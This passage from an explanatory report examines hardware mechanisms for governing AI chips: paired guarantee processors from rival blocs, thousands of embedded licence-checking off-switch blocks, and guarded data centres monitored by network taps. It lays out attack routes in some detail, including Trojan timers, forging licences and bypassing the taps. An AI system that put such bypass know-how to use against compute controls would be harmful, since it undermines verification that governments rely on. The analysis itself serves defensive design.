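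Some of the components already exist. Aarne and Petrie point to OpenTitan, Caliptra and seL4, an open-source operating system kernel, as promising models that designers might use directly. They are more doubtful about commercial chipmakers' security modules because those companies hurry to beat competitors, usually plan for weaker attackers than a hostile state, and often tie their security features closely to the rest of their chips. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to start with an interim standard based on existing technology, which would be better than nothing, and replace it later.

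The enclosures are harder to check than the logic. Each bloc could build the enclosures for its rival's chips. The builder would have a strong incentive to make them hard to open, and it would find a hidden weakness difficult to exploit if it were kept away from the finished chips.

### Two processors from rival blocs

The paired version of flexHEG reduces how much silicon both sides must trust. Each bloc makes its own guarantee processor to a common specification, and the device locks if the two disagree. Neither bloc has to inspect the other's processor to be sure that processor cannot grant forbidden permissions by itself. Countries outside both blocs could also rely on the device if they believed the blocs were not colluding.

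The part that both blocs must check is the comparison circuit, which could be very simple. Comparing two 64-bit outputs takes 64 XOR gates, plus 63 OR gates to combine their results into a single signal. At the average cell size on Puschner's 90-nanometre chip, these 127 gates would cover about 600 square micrometres, which an electron microscope could image in less than a minute once someone had prepared the sample. A practical circuit would need more gates to handle timing and record that the device is locked, but it would still be tiny compared with a processor.

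Pairing is much weaker against sabotage. If either processor deliberately gives a wrong answer, the outputs differ and the device locks. A bloc could hide a timer in its own processor and disable its rival's accelerators on a chosen date, which is what Yuyuantiantan suspected of the H20. The paired design seems to keep part of the danger that led Aarne and Petrie to reject having each bloc build the processors for the other's chips. The blocs could agree on a procedure for unlocking devices after a mismatch, but an attacker might abuse it.

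Two honest processors will also produce different reports if each draws its own random number. The designers could have both processors contribute to a shared random number, or let each sign separately and have the verifier check both signatures. A processor could also leak a secret through the timing of its answers, even if the answers are correct and match the other processor's. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the integration would be somewhat complicated and leave the details to others.

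A flaw in the accelerator remains as serious as before. If the accelerator sends both processors the same false operation count, their reports will match and both will be false.

### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

An owner might bypass a single governance processor by cutting or rerouting a few connections. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across the accelerator. Each performs some essential task, such as adding numbers or directing data, and refuses to work without recent permission. The process has four steps:

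1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner passes to whoever has the authority to approve its use.
2. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key, which produces a licence.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into the chip, then adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Every operation reduces the allowance by one, and the block stops working when it reaches zero.

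The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Petrie chose this arrangement because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded room, but withholding permission requires no signal.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie calculates that, with 36 trillion earlier licences, the chance that a new number matches one of them is about 1 in 10^25. (His assumptions actually give 3.6 trillion licences, which makes a match even less likely.)

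A block that checks signatures needs about 9,000 gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

of them. On an 800-square-millimetre die, that corresponds to about 4 square millimetres, with each block roughly 20 micrometres across.

Another of the paper's area figures looks wrong. It gives 20 square micrometres at 40 nanometres for a block's AES encryption circuit. That area would hold only about 18 average-sized cells from Puschner's 40-nanometre chip, and an AES circuit needs thousands of gates. The alternative blocks based on AES would therefore be larger than the paper implies, although they might still fit.

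Having so many blocks makes it easier to detect a foundry that disables them. Petrie reasons that an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks to use the chip. If a foundry altered half of the 10,000 blocks, an inspector who examined 20 at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of missing every altered block, assuming the inspector could recognise the alteration. Imaging 20 blocks would take less than 20 minutes at the speed for a 28-nanometre chip, and perhaps a few hours on a current chip. The inspector could also check that the public key in the silicon matches the published one, provided the designer stored it in visible wiring and not in the doping.

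Even if the sampled blocks pass inspection, an owner might find a way to run a workload through circuits that no block controls. Petrie proposes auditing the layout to confirm that several blocks guard every path. Software could do much of this, but it would need the confidential layout file for the whole accelerator. Inspectors would then have to check that the silicon matches this layout across all 800 square millimetres, because a bypass could be anywhere. Petrie recommends taking apart and imaging a sample of the manufactured chips, which would take one microscope years per die.

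The design looks worse from the buyer's side, because the redundancy that makes the off-switch hard to remove also gives a saboteur thousands more places to interfere. Petrie notes that a fault in any local part of an AI chip would make the whole computation faulty, so a saboteur trying to shut down a rival's accelerator might need to alter just one block. A random sample of 20 of the 10,000 blocks would have a 0.2% chance of including it. Imaging all of them would take about six days at the 28-nanometre speed, but the saboteur could also hide a timer elsewhere on the chip.

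Nvidia objects that kill switches create single points of failure. Because the blocks are scattered, there is no single point where the switch can be bypassed, but every block depends on the authoriser. Someone who stole its signing keys could issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy of them could permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes secure storage, encrypted backups in widely separated places, different keys for different batches, and requiring several parties to cooperate to sign. Licences would last for days so that a network failure would not stop a data centre.

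The random number generators are another common weakness. If a Trojan made them repeat earlier numbers, old licences would work again, and Petrie concedes that their integrity is difficult to verify. Some blocks could instead keep a count of used licences in permanent memory. Five years of daily licences would need about 2,000 bits, but writing to this memory requires a high voltage from a shared source, which an attacker might disable.

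Petrie also describes a block that doesn't use cryptography, in case somebody breaks the algorithms. The block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each licence must reveal 50 of them, chosen at random. After 100 licences, an attacker might know half the secret and would have to guess about 25 bits to forge the next licence. Petrie estimates this would take a year at one guess per second.

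That estimate is too high if the attacker can request a new random selection before each guess. The attacker either knows a given bit or has an even chance of guessing it, so the probability of getting each bit right is 3/4, and the probability of getting all 50 is

(3/4)^50 ≈ 1 in 1.8 million.

At two seconds per attempt, this would take about six weeks on average. The attacker would have to repeat the work for every block, so the scheme might still protect a chip with thousands of them. But whoever loads the secrets could keep a copy, as with any key loaded at the factory.

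Designers already know how to make the main parts, including compact signature checkers and random number generators of around 70 transistors. Adding them to an accelerator would take longer than a firmware update, since CSIS says that major changes to a chip's design and manufacture typically take two to three years. Petrie has separately proposed a firmware-based off-switch as a faster but weaker option. The main adversary he considers is a secret, non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. His more ambitious case is a state that takes part in designing and making the chips, which is the case that matters most to a rival government.

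### Guarded data centres instead of trusted chips

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft open to corrections, advises researchers to put much less effort into accelerators that two rival states can both trust. It says nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. It also says doping Trojans are nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. That is somewhat too pessimistic for a small block but may be fair for a whole accelerator.

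The draft's alternative is to monitor existing accelerators from outside. The operator would put them in groups, perhaps of a few hundred for running finished models, and let data in and out only through monitored links. A device called a network tap would hash everything that crossed a link. The other state would receive the hashes, while the operator kept the data.

Later, the verifier would pick some of the hashes at random, and the operator would have to enter the matching data into a sealed computer system inside the data centre. If the data did not produce the same hashes, the operator would fail the check. The system would then repeat the computation. For example, if the records showed that a permitted model had answered a prompt, the system would run the same model on the same prompt and compare the answers.

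Each state would use its own small, trusted computers to control the test. The heavy work could run on an ordinary, untrusted accelerator because the trusted computers would not send it the operator's claimed answer, which a compromised accelerator could otherwise copy. The system would release a verdict only if both states' computers agreed, and optical splitters would let each side see exactly what the other received.

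The splitters are among the few parts that both sides must inspect. The simplest type is made of fused glass fibres and has no transistors in which to hide a Trojan. Inspectors would also examine the one-way links and the cables, and could take randomly chosen parts to a laboratory. Guards, cameras, and radio and acoustic sensors would watch for connections that bypass the taps. The draft's target is a system that takes weeks or months to install and costs less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

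A Trojan in a monitored accelerator could still perform a hidden computation. The result would normally have to leave the building to be useful to the operator, and the tap would record it. The draft would require almost all outgoing data to be reproducible from the incoming data, so an unexplained message would stand out. The draft also proposes checks on the accelerators' memory to expose hidden work that stays inside. Training is harder to cover than running finished models, because many more accelerators exchange data at very high speed. The monitored area might have to include the whole cluster, or the taps would have to work on its much faster internal links.

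Repeating the computation on the same make of accelerator leaves another gap, because if both machines contained a Trojan that hid information in a model's answers in the same way, the answers would match. Using accelerators from different makers would help, but small differences in rounding can make their results differ even without a Trojan. The draft cites Verde, a system that controls the order of the calculations and obtained identical results on several accelerators, all made by Nvidia.

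Separate groups have built or studied other pieces. Researchers at Rice University built NetWarden, a fast network device that removes hidden signals from traffic. Another prototype, SAFER PATH, used a small trusted controller to supervise untrusted processors, but its 30 processors were identical cores on one reprogrammable chip, so it did not test the variety of hardware that its security model calls for. The engineering firm Amodo Design is studying how to fit taps to AI data centres. Testing the whole system against skilled attackers would provide much stronger evidence.

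The draft leaves open how to install the equipment securely and how to respond to a mismatch. A failed check might mean cheating, a software fault or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. False alarms could destroy the agreement if the verifier treats every error as a violation, but an operator that can blame every error on a malfunction can cheat with little risk of punishment. Each deliberate fault also leaks one bit of information, so the parties would need to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

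None of this would have resolved China's complaint about the H20. The taps would let another state check what a Chinese data centre had computed, but would not help China find out whether its accelerators contained an off-switch. Isolating the accelerators from the internet could block a remote command, but not a timer already inside the chip.
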